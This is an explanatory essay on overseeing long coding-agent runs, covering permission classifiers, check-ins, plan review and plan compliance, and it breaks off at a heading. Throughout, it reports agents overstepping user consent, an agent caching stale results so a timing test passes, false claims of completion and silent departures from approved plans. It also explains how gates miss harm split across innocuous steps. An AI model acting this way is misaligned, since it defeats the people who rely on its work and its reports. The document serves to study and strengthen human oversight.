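In March 2026, Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a run of 2,347 steps, the median in SWE-Marathon, would include about nine mistaken blocks. After most of them, the agent would only have to try again.

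Anthropic also tested auto mode on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Auto mode missed about nine of them (17%), which is a more worrying result. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

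In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but found something in the conversation that looked like approval, and didn't check whether it covered the action. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, and the agent tried to overwrite the project's shared history, which the request didn't authorise. The analyst could cause the same problem by writing "remove anything the old report no longer needs", which might seem to authorise deleting the table.

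Judging consent is difficult because people rarely state exactly what they are permitting. A stricter classifier would miss fewer overreaching actions but would also block actions that the user had clearly requested. The quick first stage missed only 6.6% of overreaching actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

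According to the current documentation, the user can clear a block only by naming both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch the agent may overwrite. The approval normally covers that action once. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) also supports stating clearly what an approval covers.

A restriction that the user states in conversation is less secure than a written rule that forbids the action, because it can be lost when the harness compresses the conversation. If the analyst writes "don't touch production", the classifier will block actions that do, but it rereads the conversation each time to find that restriction. Once compression has removed the message, the restriction may no longer apply.

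In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study comparing auto mode with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in the session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, but the gap between them and auto mode is very large. At the time of the report, Claude Code users were approving 97% of prompts, although they rejected 39% of plans.

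Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Agents did serious harm that users hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Separately, the company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward.

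None of these results updates the 17% figure, because the testers' commands were clearly dangerous and Apollo's attacks were malicious, whereas the 52 original cases came from agents that were trying to help. Anthropic has since changed both the classifier's model and its rules, so the rate today could be quite different.

When Wu and colleagues ran auto mode on their tasks with hidden harm, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when the agent ran without approval. They used an OpenAI model as the classifier instead of Anthropic's default, so the exact figure may not apply to the standard product. But the standard product probably has the same weakness, because the classifier can't judge what an existing tool will do if it hasn't seen the tool's code.

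Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The analyst could reasonably let auto mode handle routine commands but keep the production password from the agent, so that a person would have to carry out any deletion.

### What gates cannot see

Gates are much less useful against goal substitution when each step is harmless on its own. Suppose the analyst's agent has run out of ways to speed up the report. It edits the script to save each night's results in a file, and later adds a line that loads the file if one exists. It then runs the timing test, which passes because the script is reading saved results instead of computing new ones.

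Auto mode doesn't check the two edits, because they change files in the project folder. The test is a shell command and may go to the classifier, but running it is harmless. A person approving each step would have little reason to object either. Saving results for later use is a standard way to speed up software, and it is wrong here only because the report has to include new sales.

A report of each step's effects wouldn't help much, because it would show a new file, a changed script and a faster run, all of which the analyst might expect. Wu and colleagues haven't tested cases where someone splits harm across innocent-looking commands, which they list as a limitation. In the analyst's case, even the combined effects look harmless unless someone compares the figures with the current sales data.

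The classifier receives the earlier tool calls, so it could in principle connect the edits. But its rules concern things like destroying data, leaking secrets and weakening security, and an agent that produces an outdated report on the analyst's own system breaks none of them.

The agent might still reach a gate when it tries to replace the live report, because auto mode blocks changes to production by default. If the request shows only that the tests passed, the analyst will probably approve it. The two engineers in Manji's study said their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data. Here, the analyst could add a sale to a test copy of the database and check whether it appears in the report.

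## How do check-ins during a long run work, and who calls for them?

A check-in lets the analyst review several hours of work together instead of a single action. The analyst might then notice that two edits that looked harmless separately have together stopped a report from reading new sales. A time or budget limit, a finished milestone, a question from the agent, or an interruption by the person can trigger a check-in, and the trigger partly determines which problems it can catch.

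### Time, budgets and milestones

Scheduled check-ins are the easiest to enforce. For example, the harness can pause the run every two hours or after the agent has spent a set amount of money. The agent doesn't have to recognise a problem, so a schedule works even on an agent that is confidently wrong. However, the timing doesn't depend on the state of the work. A pause at hour four might fall in the middle of a rewrite, when the report doesn't run and there is little to judge.

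A budget limit works well for catching an agent that keeps retrying a failing approach, if someone has realistically estimated what the task should take. The analyst allowed eight hours, so an alert at that limit would come two hours after the agent began reusing old results. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who step in when an agent takes too much time or money, 63% wanted it to check in when it took more than they expected, compared with 20% of the others.

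A milestone check-in happens when the agent has finished a piece of work that someone can examine, such as a rewritten lookup. It can catch a mistake before later work builds on it, but only if the agent has really reached the milestone. In the same survey, 41% of developers said they often saw agents claim to be finished when parts were missing or broken.

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested whether agents can accurately report their progress through a task. The agents handled simulated telecoms problems and had to end each message to the customer with a label for the current stage: gathering information, ready to act, partway through, or finished. The researchers compared each label with the actual state of the simulated system. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the right label at least 87% of the time before they acted and after they finished, but only 6% to 12% of the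 time in between.

When models mislabelled the middle stage of a task, they usually chose an earlier stage, which would only delay a milestone check-in. Among the models that did worst at this stage, 10% to 18% of the wrong labels were for completion, which is a more dangerous error. Ignoring a formatting fault, GPT-6 Astra labelled the middle stage correctly every time, but it recognised that it had finished only 48% of the time. In a separate set of scripted tasks, false claims of completion rose from 6% to 64% when the researchers removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system.

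These percentages come from customer-service conversations, so they may not apply to eight hours of programming. But the analyst can avoid relying on the agent's word by having the harness compare every column of the old and new reports and call the check-in only when they match.

### A question from the agent

The agent can ask a question when a decision comes up. Suppose it finds that the discounts table holds both planned and actual discounts, and can't tell which the report needs. The analyst can settle that in a minute, and nobody would have known to schedule a check-in for it. But the agent has to recognise that there is a choice early enough for the answer to matter. An agent that treats using stored results as an ordinary way to save time won't ask about them.

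Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morae*, studied what happens when agents don't ask. Four blind or low-vision people used a web agent for a week. The agent reported completing 484 tasks but had completed only 189 correctly. In 182 of the others, the request had left something open and the agent had made the choice itself. One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent picked one of several at the same price without mentioning the other flavours. The researchers interviewed participants about a sample of these tasks and found that in 95% of the ambiguous cases, the person had never realised there were options. The participants couldn't easily follow the agent on screen, and someone who leaves an agent running for hours is in a similar position.

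Peng and colleagues then built Morae, an agent that looks for such choices at every step. It writes questions, such as whether several options fit the request or whether the request leaves out a necessary detail, and answers them from what it has seen so far. If it finds no ambiguity, it carries on. If it finds one and knows enough to describe the options, it pauses and presents them. If it doesn't know enough, it gathers more information first, so that the person gets a question they can answer.

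The researchers tested this on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause. They counted a pause as correct only if it came at the exact step they had marked in advance.

| Method | Share of needed pauses it made | Share of its pauses that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to pause when preferences are unclear | 19% | 60% |
| Operator, OpenAI's web agent at the time | 59% | 59% |
| Morae | 70% | 60% |

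The first row is the most useful for anyone writing instructions to an agent. The agent in that row was told to ask when unsure and given three examples, but it asked fewer than a fifth of the questions it should have. Morae did much better, but about 40% of its pauses were unnecessary or came too early. On tasks that needed no pause, Morae succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 56% for Operator.

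Ten other blind or low-vision people then tried nine tasks on three websites. They completed an average of 5.5 tasks with Morae, 3.9 with Operator and 2.6 with a basic agent. With Morae, more of their choices also matched their preferences, but tasks took longer, at 129 seconds each compared with 87 for Operator and 56 for the basic agent. Morae ran on GPT-4o, and newer models may recognise ambiguity better. But the test tasks took about five steps each, and in a run of several thousand steps an agent has far more chances to skip a necessary question or ask a needless one.

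An agent can keep working while some questions wait. *Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping these questions with the task until the person returns, and using a stronger signal for urgent ones. For example, an agent could save a question about the report's date format while it tunes the queries. Someone running several agents might want the agents' questions grouped, though grouping can delay an urgent decision. Jin and colleagues built a prototype but haven't reported testing it with users.

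### An interruption by the person

A person can interrupt the agent because they know something it doesn't, or because they have changed their mind. If finance asks for a new column three hours into the run, only the analyst can pass that on. A person can also catch errors that the agent doesn't recognise, but only if they are watching and can tell from the screen what the agent is doing.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Approval gates are built for risky commands, so they wouldn't catch much of what developers interrupt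 to correct. The figures are self-reported by volunteers and don't show how many of the agent's mistakes developers missed.

### Who stops the work in practice

The largest study of this question is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), based on the use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. It measures work in turns. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes or asks something, or when the person interrupts.

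New users, those with fewer than 50 sessions, automatically approved all of Claude's actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since someone who approves every action can redirect the agent at the next prompt and has little need to interrupt. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, which would need more input anyway.

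The study lists the most common reasons for stopping on each side:

| Why Claude stops | Share | Why people interrupt | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was taking too long, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
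| To ask for a password or other access it needed | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Some of the corrections people gave may have answered questions that Claude should have asked. But many interruptions had nothing to do with an error, so the interruption rate doesn't directly measure how often agents go wrong.

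On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification "more than twice as often as on minimal-complexity tasks". Anthropic also found that Claude asked questions more often than people interrupted it, but gave no ratio for that comparison.

Claude rated the complexity of the tasks and identified the reasons for stopping, and Anthropic's staff could not check these judgments against the conversations because privacy rules kept them from reading them. The sessions come from one company's product and mostly involve software. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as plan mode might affect how often it asks.

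*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is an independent dataset of almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. Users therefore stopped the work more often than the agent did, the reverse of Anthropic's finding. The developers were early adopters who may not be typical, and the two teams may have counted questions differently. Still, Anthropic's result is not enough reason to expect that an agent will usually speak up first.

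Baumann and colleagues also found that users most often objected after the agent had stopped. They corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, based on a language model's labels of the conversations. Correcting an agent afterwards wastes little time when the median turn lasts about 20 seconds, as it did here, but is much less attractive after eight hours. About 99.9% of turns were shorter than 55 minutes in this dataset and shorter than about 45 in Anthropic's, so neither study shows how people supervise a run that lasts all day.

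### Can models handle more autonomy than they get?

Anthropic argues that its figures show a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. The longest turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, and they grew smoothly rather than jumping with each new model. Anthropic takes this as a sign that existing models had unused capacity and that users were coming to trust them with more.

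Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. It acknowledges that this estimate isn't directly comparable to the length of a turn, because METR measures human working time.

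The employee data supports a modest version of the claim. At one company, people intervened less while results improved, though Claude judged the results, and both the models and the employees' skills could have improved over those months. It doesn't follow that fewer check-ins would be safe on longer tasks, because someone still has to find the failures when a model succeeds only half the time.

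When Anthropic collected its data, new users of Claude Code had to approve actions unless they changed the settings. Auto mode has since replaced that default, and in October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The 20% figure for new users therefore reflects how people worked under the old settings.

### What people find when they check a trajectory

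Stopping the agent only helps if the person can then find the error. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research agent that browses websites and runs code. It shows its plan, a written account of each action, and screenshots.

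In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as someone supervising several agents might. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant ordering food believed the agent's log entry that it had added three items to the cart, although the cart showed only two.

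Participants found the full trajectory long and repetitive, so the second study tested three kinds of summary for finished runs: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. The tasks differed between formats, so the comparison is rough.

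Participants often said they accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. The analyst could easily make the same mistake with the stored results, because each step that led to them looks sensible.

For the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full trajectory and linked each item to its evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. They used the new design for four answers and the ordinary display for the other four.

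| Result | Ordinary display | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when they correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new design seems to have saved time, though with so few participants the difference could be due to chance. It made no meaningful difference to accuracy, and people who were fooled became more confident. One possible reason is that the design put a green tick beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, even when the claim was wrong. The researchers prepared these lists by hand but followed the agent's own account.

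The study is a limited guide to check-ins because participants reviewed short, finished research tasks. They could also look up the answers in a browser, which may have narrowed the gap between the designs. Someone returning to a half-finished programming task has more to read and fewer ways to check it quickly.

### What a useful check-in contains

A person returning after four hours needs to know what the agent is trying to do, what has changed since they approved the plan, what they can check for themselves, and what they have to decide. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a list of planned steps with a tick beside each finished one, an estimate of the time remaining, and a stop button that summarises the work so far. These help the person see how far the work has got, but a tick beside "speed up the queries" would not show whether the agent had improved the queries or stored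 their results.

Suppose the analyst has rejected the plan to drop columns, and the agent is now trying to speed up the full report. A poor update at hour four might read:

> The slowest queries are much faster, and the report now runs in 18 minutes instead of 50. The figures still look correct. I'm still working on speeding it up, and the 10-minute target is achievable.

A more useful one would be longer:

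> You asked for the nightly report to run in under 10 minutes, with every figure in every column unchanged. It now takes 18 minutes, down from 50.
>
> The approved plan relied on new indexes, but these only cut the time to 25 minutes. A rewrite of the discount lookup, which was not in the plan, saved another seven. Both changes are in the test copy only.
>
> The attached file compares the old and new reports for last night's sales, column by column, and shows no differences. It does not test a night with late returns. You can check the new version by adding a sale to the test copy and running the report.
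>
> The remaining ideas would probably save three or four minutes, which is not enough. Calculating part of the report earlier in the day would be faster but would leave out later sales. Should the report always use current sales data, even if it misses the target? Until you answer, I will work only on changes that use current data.

Even if the poor update is accurate about the running time, it only encourages the analyst and gives them nothing to act on. "Within reach" also hides the most important fact, that the agent is running out of ideas.

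When the agent restates the request, the analyst can catch a change in the goal. If the agent had written "with the main figures unchanged", the misunderstanding about columns would be visible again. Ideally, the harness should show the original wording from its records beside the agent's version, because an agent that has drifted may present its new goal as the original one.

The account of what has changed saves the analyst from rereading the plan. Several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study asked to see more clearly how a revised plan differed from the previous one. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 59% of developers who step in because agents change more than they were asked to wanted a check-in when the agent departs from its plan, compared with 34% of the others.

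The comparison file and the test copy let the analyst check the agent's account, which the participant who trusted the food order's log did not do. They also show what the agent hasn't tested. Jin and colleagues similarly recommend that an interface show uncertainty when the agent can't establish the current state.

The agent hasn't stored any results by hour four, but the question at the end of the better update still makes the check-in worthwhile. If the analyst answers that the report must always use current data, the agent has an explicit instruction against the shortcut two hours before it might take it. The harness can also run the test-sale check before each later check-in, in case the agent doesn't follow the instruction.

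## Do people notice what is wrong with a plan?

If the plan has the agent dropping columns and the analyst only finds out at the hour-four check-in, half the working time has been spent on that mistake. Reading the plan takes a few minutes and could prevent this, but only if the analyst notices the mistake. The evidence on whether people notice such mistakes is mixed. In some studies, people improve plans by adding facts and preferences that the agent had no access to. In others, they approve flawed plans that look reasonable and trust the agent more than they should.

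### How closely people read plans

Felder and colleagues interviewed 10 practitioners before designing Waypoint. Six said that they skim plans, limit their reading time or approve plans with little review. One spends less than five minutes on a plan, and another reads a page at most. Five had accepted plans that they didn't fully understand.

Habit explains part of this, since one person said that an agent's repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to keep pressing Enter. But some of the skimming is deliberate. People often accepted a plan they only partly understood because they could undo the changes or expected to check the result. The developer who gives a plan less than five minutes then reads the code line by line. Skimming the plan can be sensible for a small change, although another developer said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during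 deployment. Skimming is much riskier on an eight-hour run, because the person checks the result only after the agent has finished.

Other developers check the plan instead of the result. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers work. When reviewing finished work, five of the 17 treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. If the plan looked good, they assumed the code was good too. One person Felder and colleagues interviewed likewise barely reviews finished code, having already seen the main parts of it in the plan.

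Each of these habits depends on a second check, since people who skim either the plan or the code rely on reading the other. On a team where one person approves plans and another approves code, both may skim because each assumes the other has looked closely. The interviews can't show how common this is. Most of the developers in the Microsoft study also gave their agents fairly small tasks, so a wrong plan would have done them less harm than it would do the analyst.

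### What an approval rate can show

A much larger group of engineers, at the software company Atlassian, used HULA for their own tasks. HULA writes code only after an engineer approves its plan. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) reports that HULA produced plans for 527 of 663 tasks and that engineers approved 433 of those plans, or 82%.

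HULA then wrote code for 376 of the approved plans. Engineers turned 95 of these into pull requests and merged 56, so about 13% of all approved plans led to merged pull requests. The share that led to adopted code may be higher, because engineers could also take over the code and finish it by hand. Code can also fail for reasons unrelated to the plan, so the low share doesn't prove that engineers were approving bad plans.

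Their survey answers were less favourable than the approval rate. Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* reports that only 36% of 109 engineers said the plans matched the approach they would take. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues report that 41% thought the plans accurately matched the work item's description. An engineer could reasonably approve a plan that differs from their own approach, but approving one that doesn't match the work item is harder to explain, unless they had corrected it first or expected to fix the code later.

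An approval rate can't show how well people review, because it also depends on how many of the plans were good. Suppose 18 out of 100 plans contain a serious mistake, and two reviewers each approve 82 plans. The careful reviewer rejects all 18 bad plans. The careless reviewer rejects 18 plans at random, and only about three of those contain a mistake, so about 15 bad plans get through.

Telling these reviewers apart requires knowing which plans were bad. A low approval rate is hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that they do more than click through, but some of the rejected plans may have been fine.

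### Can people tell a good plan from a bad one?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports results from 248 people, recruited online, who each worked through six everyday tasks with an agent in a simulation. The agent's plans were correct for three of the tasks and flawed for the other three. One group could edit the plans, another could check and correct each action during the run, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

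Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. In the groups that couldn't edit, 79% to 97% of people trusted each flawed plan, and 81% to 97% trusted each correct one. Their judgements matched the researchers' ratings about half the time, the same as if they had trusted every plan.

Trusting a flawed plan wasn't always a mistake. When nobody stepped in, the agent paid a credit card bill correctly 78% of the time despite a flaw in its plan. The currency task is a clearer test because the agent's original plan always failed. The plan put two transactions into one step, but the software could take only one action per step, so one transaction never happened. At least 80% of the people who couldn't edit this plan trusted it. Only 10% to 13% of those who could edit it got a correct result, even though the tutorial had covered the one-action rule.

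The table shows what editing did when the agent then ran without further help. The researchers rated each plan's quality from 1 to 5.

| Task | Agent's plan | Quality, no editing | Quality, editing allowed | Correct results, no editing | Correct results, editing allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | Flawed | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0% | 10% |
| Paying a credit card bill | Flawed | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% |
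| Booking a TV repair | Flawed | 3.0 | 2.7 | 44% | 36% |
| Setting an alarm | Correct | 5.0 | 4.3 | 95% | 75% |
| Booking flights | Correct | 5.0 | 4.6 | 98% | 92% |
| Planning a trip | Correct | 5.0 | 4.7 | 6% | 3% |

Editing helped only with the currency task. It lowered the quality of all three correct plans, and on the alarm task the share of correct results fell by 20 percentage points. When He and colleagues combined all the groups, editing made a statistically significant difference to the results only on the currency and alarm tasks.

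One likely reason is that participants were editing plans for invented tasks in a format they had just learned. They had no knowledge of their own to add and many chances to introduce errors. Those who could edit plans also reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and were less confident in the plans. Their lower confidence didn't help them pick out the flawed ones. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

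About a third of the runs that started from a high-quality plan still ended in a wrong result. On the trip task, the plan was fine, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people check each action raised the share of correct results on this task from 6% to 23%. Across all six tasks, people who could both edit plans and check actions got 56% right, compared with 54% when the agent worked alone, a difference too small to mean much.

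The agent in this experiment ran on GPT-3.5, which is several generations behind today's models. A current agent would be less likely to write the faulty currency plan, and it might repair a clumsy edit instead of following it. If most plans are now correct, the mistakes that remain are probably harder for reviewers to see.

People also have trouble choosing the better of two plans. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 126 people answer maths and trivia questions using plans written by language models. For each question, participants saw two plans, picked the one they expected to help more, and then followed one of the two, assigned at random. The researchers counted a plan as more helpful if it led people to the right answer more often and faster. Most people preferred the more helpful plan for 52% of maths questions and 55.7% of trivia questions, where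 guessing would give 50%. Participants did about equally well whether or not they got the plan they had picked.

Appearance explained more of the participants' choices than usefulness did. They tended to prefer shorter plans and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. In one maths case, everyone chose a neatly structured plan that gave a wrong answer over a correct plan with an unnecessary last step. People noticed some flaws only when they tried the plan. For a question about the film director Andrew Stanton, most people preferred a plan that told them to look for his "biggest box office hit" to one that asked for his "major films", but searching for that phrase led five of them to an irrelevant page.

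Most of the plans in this study were valid, and choosing the better of two valid plans is harder than spotting a serious mistake. The participants also followed the plans themselves, whereas the analyst's agent will do the work. However, Balepur and colleagues gave the same plans to an agent running on GPT-4o, and people were no better at predicting which would suit the agent. The plan they preferred was the better one for the agent on 55% of maths questions and 49% of trivia questions. Having GPT-4o choose instead made little difference. It picked the plan that was more helpful to people 59% of the time for maths and 56% for trivia.

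### What a reviewer can add

The participants in both experiments were working on tasks that someone else had set, but people who review plans for their own work often have information that the agent can't find. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues tested HULA without human help on 369 of Atlassian's past work items. On average, its planner found 30% of the files that engineers had changed, compared with 86% on a public set of open-source tasks. Atlassian's descriptions were typically about a quarter as long as those in the public set, so its engineers were probably relying on a lot of knowledge that nobody had written down.

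The developers in the Microsoft interviews said they added this kind of knowledge while planning, by telling the agent which of several approaches to use and asking it to follow the company's coding practices. One sometimes wrote the crucial code and included it in the plan. But they also found it hard to know how much to explain, because the agent could miss a requirement that was obvious to them. "Without changing any figure" may seem just as obvious to the analyst.

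Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, tried to measure how much a person helps an agent, using a second language model to simulate the person. The Magentic-UI agent, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also used, ran on GPT-4o and worked on 162 research questions. The simulated user commented on the agent's plan, helped when the agent asked, and answered the question itself if the agent didn't.

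| Who helped the agent | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 30.3% |
| A more capable model with no extra information | 42.6% |
| The same model with notes on how to solve each question | 51.9% |

Information helped more than ability here, which is encouraging for a reviewer who knows the task well but isn't a better programmer than the agent. However, the notes included a human-written plan for solving the question, which is far more than most reviewers have. The researchers told the simulated user not to give away the answer, but it still did in about 6% of tasks.

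The experiment also can't show how much of the improvement came from reviewing plans. The better-informed user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, and those answers alone could account for most of the gain. A simulated user reads every plan it receives, unlike many real reviewers.

Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 real people use the system. The participants often edited plans before the agent started, usually to add their preferences, which the agent could not have found through research. On the question about annual passes for the Seattle Aquarium, the agent assumed that the user lived outside Washington State, and only the user could know whether that was true.

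But people didn't always act on the problems they noticed. One participant saw that the agent was looking for aquarium prices somewhere other than the official website, said this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway.

### Does a clearer plan lead to better review?

Felder and colleagues compared Waypoint's itemised plans with ordinary ones by asking 16 developers to plan two new features for a bookmark manager whose code they had never seen. Each developer used Waypoint for one feature and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for the other, and decided when each plan was ready for the agent to carry out.

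Participants spent an average of 18.0 minutes reviewing and revising the plan with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes with the ordinary plan modes, including the time the agent spent on revisions. They asked for 21 rounds of revision with each, but they raised more points with Waypoint, and different ones.

| What participants raised | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tests or other evidence | 20 | 6 |
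| What the software must do | 15 | 7 |
| How to build it | 6 | 7 |
| Requests for clarification or detail | 25 | 14 |
| How the plan was presented | 7 | 12 |
| Managing the agent or the session | 2 | 8 |
| Agreement with part of the plan | 8 | 0 |

With Waypoint, people spent less of their effort making the plan readable than with the ordinary plan modes, and more of it on what the software should do and how to prove that it worked. One developer, for example, wanted the software to keep deleted bookmarks for 30 days and show how many days remained, a preference the agent couldn't have worked out from the code. People still reviewed selectively, and in seven of the 32 sessions they raised nothing.

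Participants were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes when they used Waypoint, with an average rating of 3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.38 for the ordinary modes. Fifteen of the 16 said that Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do. But their scores on a short quiz from memory did not differ significantly between Waypoint and the ordinary modes.

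This could mean that a well-organised plan makes people feel better informed than they are, or that the quiz was too crude. It had only three questions, two of them about the existing code, so it barely tested whether people could judge the plan's scope, assumptions and evidence. Felder and colleagues argue that reviewers who can judge these don't need to understand the whole codebase.

The study also can't show whether the extra ten minutes prevented any mistakes. The researchers didn't plant errors in the plans, and the written requirements for both features were clear. Agents later carried out all 32 plans and built another 16 versions without a plan. Every version passed the tests of the required features, but those tests didn't cover the user interface.

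Participants who felt readier because they had added tests and corrected requirements were probably right to be confident, but if the layout alone reassured them, Waypoint could make a bad plan easier to approve. Researchers could test this by putting the same false assumption into plans in both formats and counting how many people approve each one.

### When review adds knowledge and when it only adds trust

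The evidence that people trust plausible plans more than they should comes from better-controlled experiments, in which He and colleagues knew which plans were flawed and Balepur and colleagues measured which plans worked. The evidence that reviewers add useful knowledge comes from more realistic settings, but those studies mostly recorded what people changed, not whether the changes improved the result. Both findings can be true because the people in these studies knew very different amounts about the tasks they were reviewing.

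Review is most likely to help when the task is the reviewer's own and the mistake is about what they want. The analyst doesn't need to understand databases to object to a plan that includes "remove the 11 columns that no query has used in 30 days". The practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed already tended to review this way, checking whether the agent had understood the request more than whether its solution would work.

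The wording of the plan matters as much as the reviewer's knowledge. An analyst who would object to removing 11 columns may well accept "select only the fields the report needs". The analyst can also read the plan carefully and still miss a problem if only the finance team knows that it opens the discount column every quarter. Asking finance to check the assumption that nobody needs that column would help more than a second reading by the analyst.

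Review is least reliable when the mistake depends on how the software will behave. The analyst can't tell from a plan whether a new index will bring the report down to 10 minutes, just as the participants in the currency task didn't see that one step would lose a transaction. Editing such technical steps could make a good plan worse. It would be safer for the analyst to ask the agent to test the step on a small sample before approving the plan.

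People may trust agents most where they are least able to check them. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied on the agent when working in unfamiliar areas. One said they usually have to trust the model on the details of a programming library they have never used. Another had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

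Better models could make people either better or worse at catching problems in plans. As agents make fewer technical mistakes, a larger share of the remaining ones should come from missing information, which a well-informed reviewer can supply. But someone who has seen 20 good plans in a row has less reason to read the next one closely.

Tools could also make technical mistakes easier to see by showing, beside each step of a plan, the action the agent expects to take, as He and colleagues suggest. In the currency task, participants would have seen two transactions in the plan's text and only one in the action. The analyst would see the new query beside the words "select only the fields the report needs", and could ask the tool to list every column the old report has and the new one doesn't.

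## Does the agent do what the approved plan says?

Suppose the analyst does spot the missing columns, has the agent add them to the plan, and approves it. The agent could still leave some out. In most tools, approval lets the agent start editing, but nothing then checks its edits against the plan.

### Why approval doesn't bind the agent

Once work starts, the plan is only one piece of text in the model's input, and the model chooses each tool call afresh.

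Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, call such plans advisory. They suggest that a plan loses influence as a run gets longer because it competes with more and more file contents, error messages and earlier reasoning. A model that has learned to fix bugs in a certain order may also fall back on that order when the plan sets a different one. Or the agent may understand the plan and still not follow it. One practitioner whom Felder and colleagues interviewed had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then omit them from the code.

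Users often complain that agents depart from approved plans. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 descriptions of failures in delegated work. In 763 of them, the agent had departed from the expected course, such as a plan it had agreed with the user. The researchers paraphrased one complaint as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." These counts don't show how often agents do this, because people mostly post about what annoys them. When the researchers asked 73 experienced users which failures they had encountered, the resulting ranking was unrelated to the Reddit ranking.

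### How to measure plan compliance

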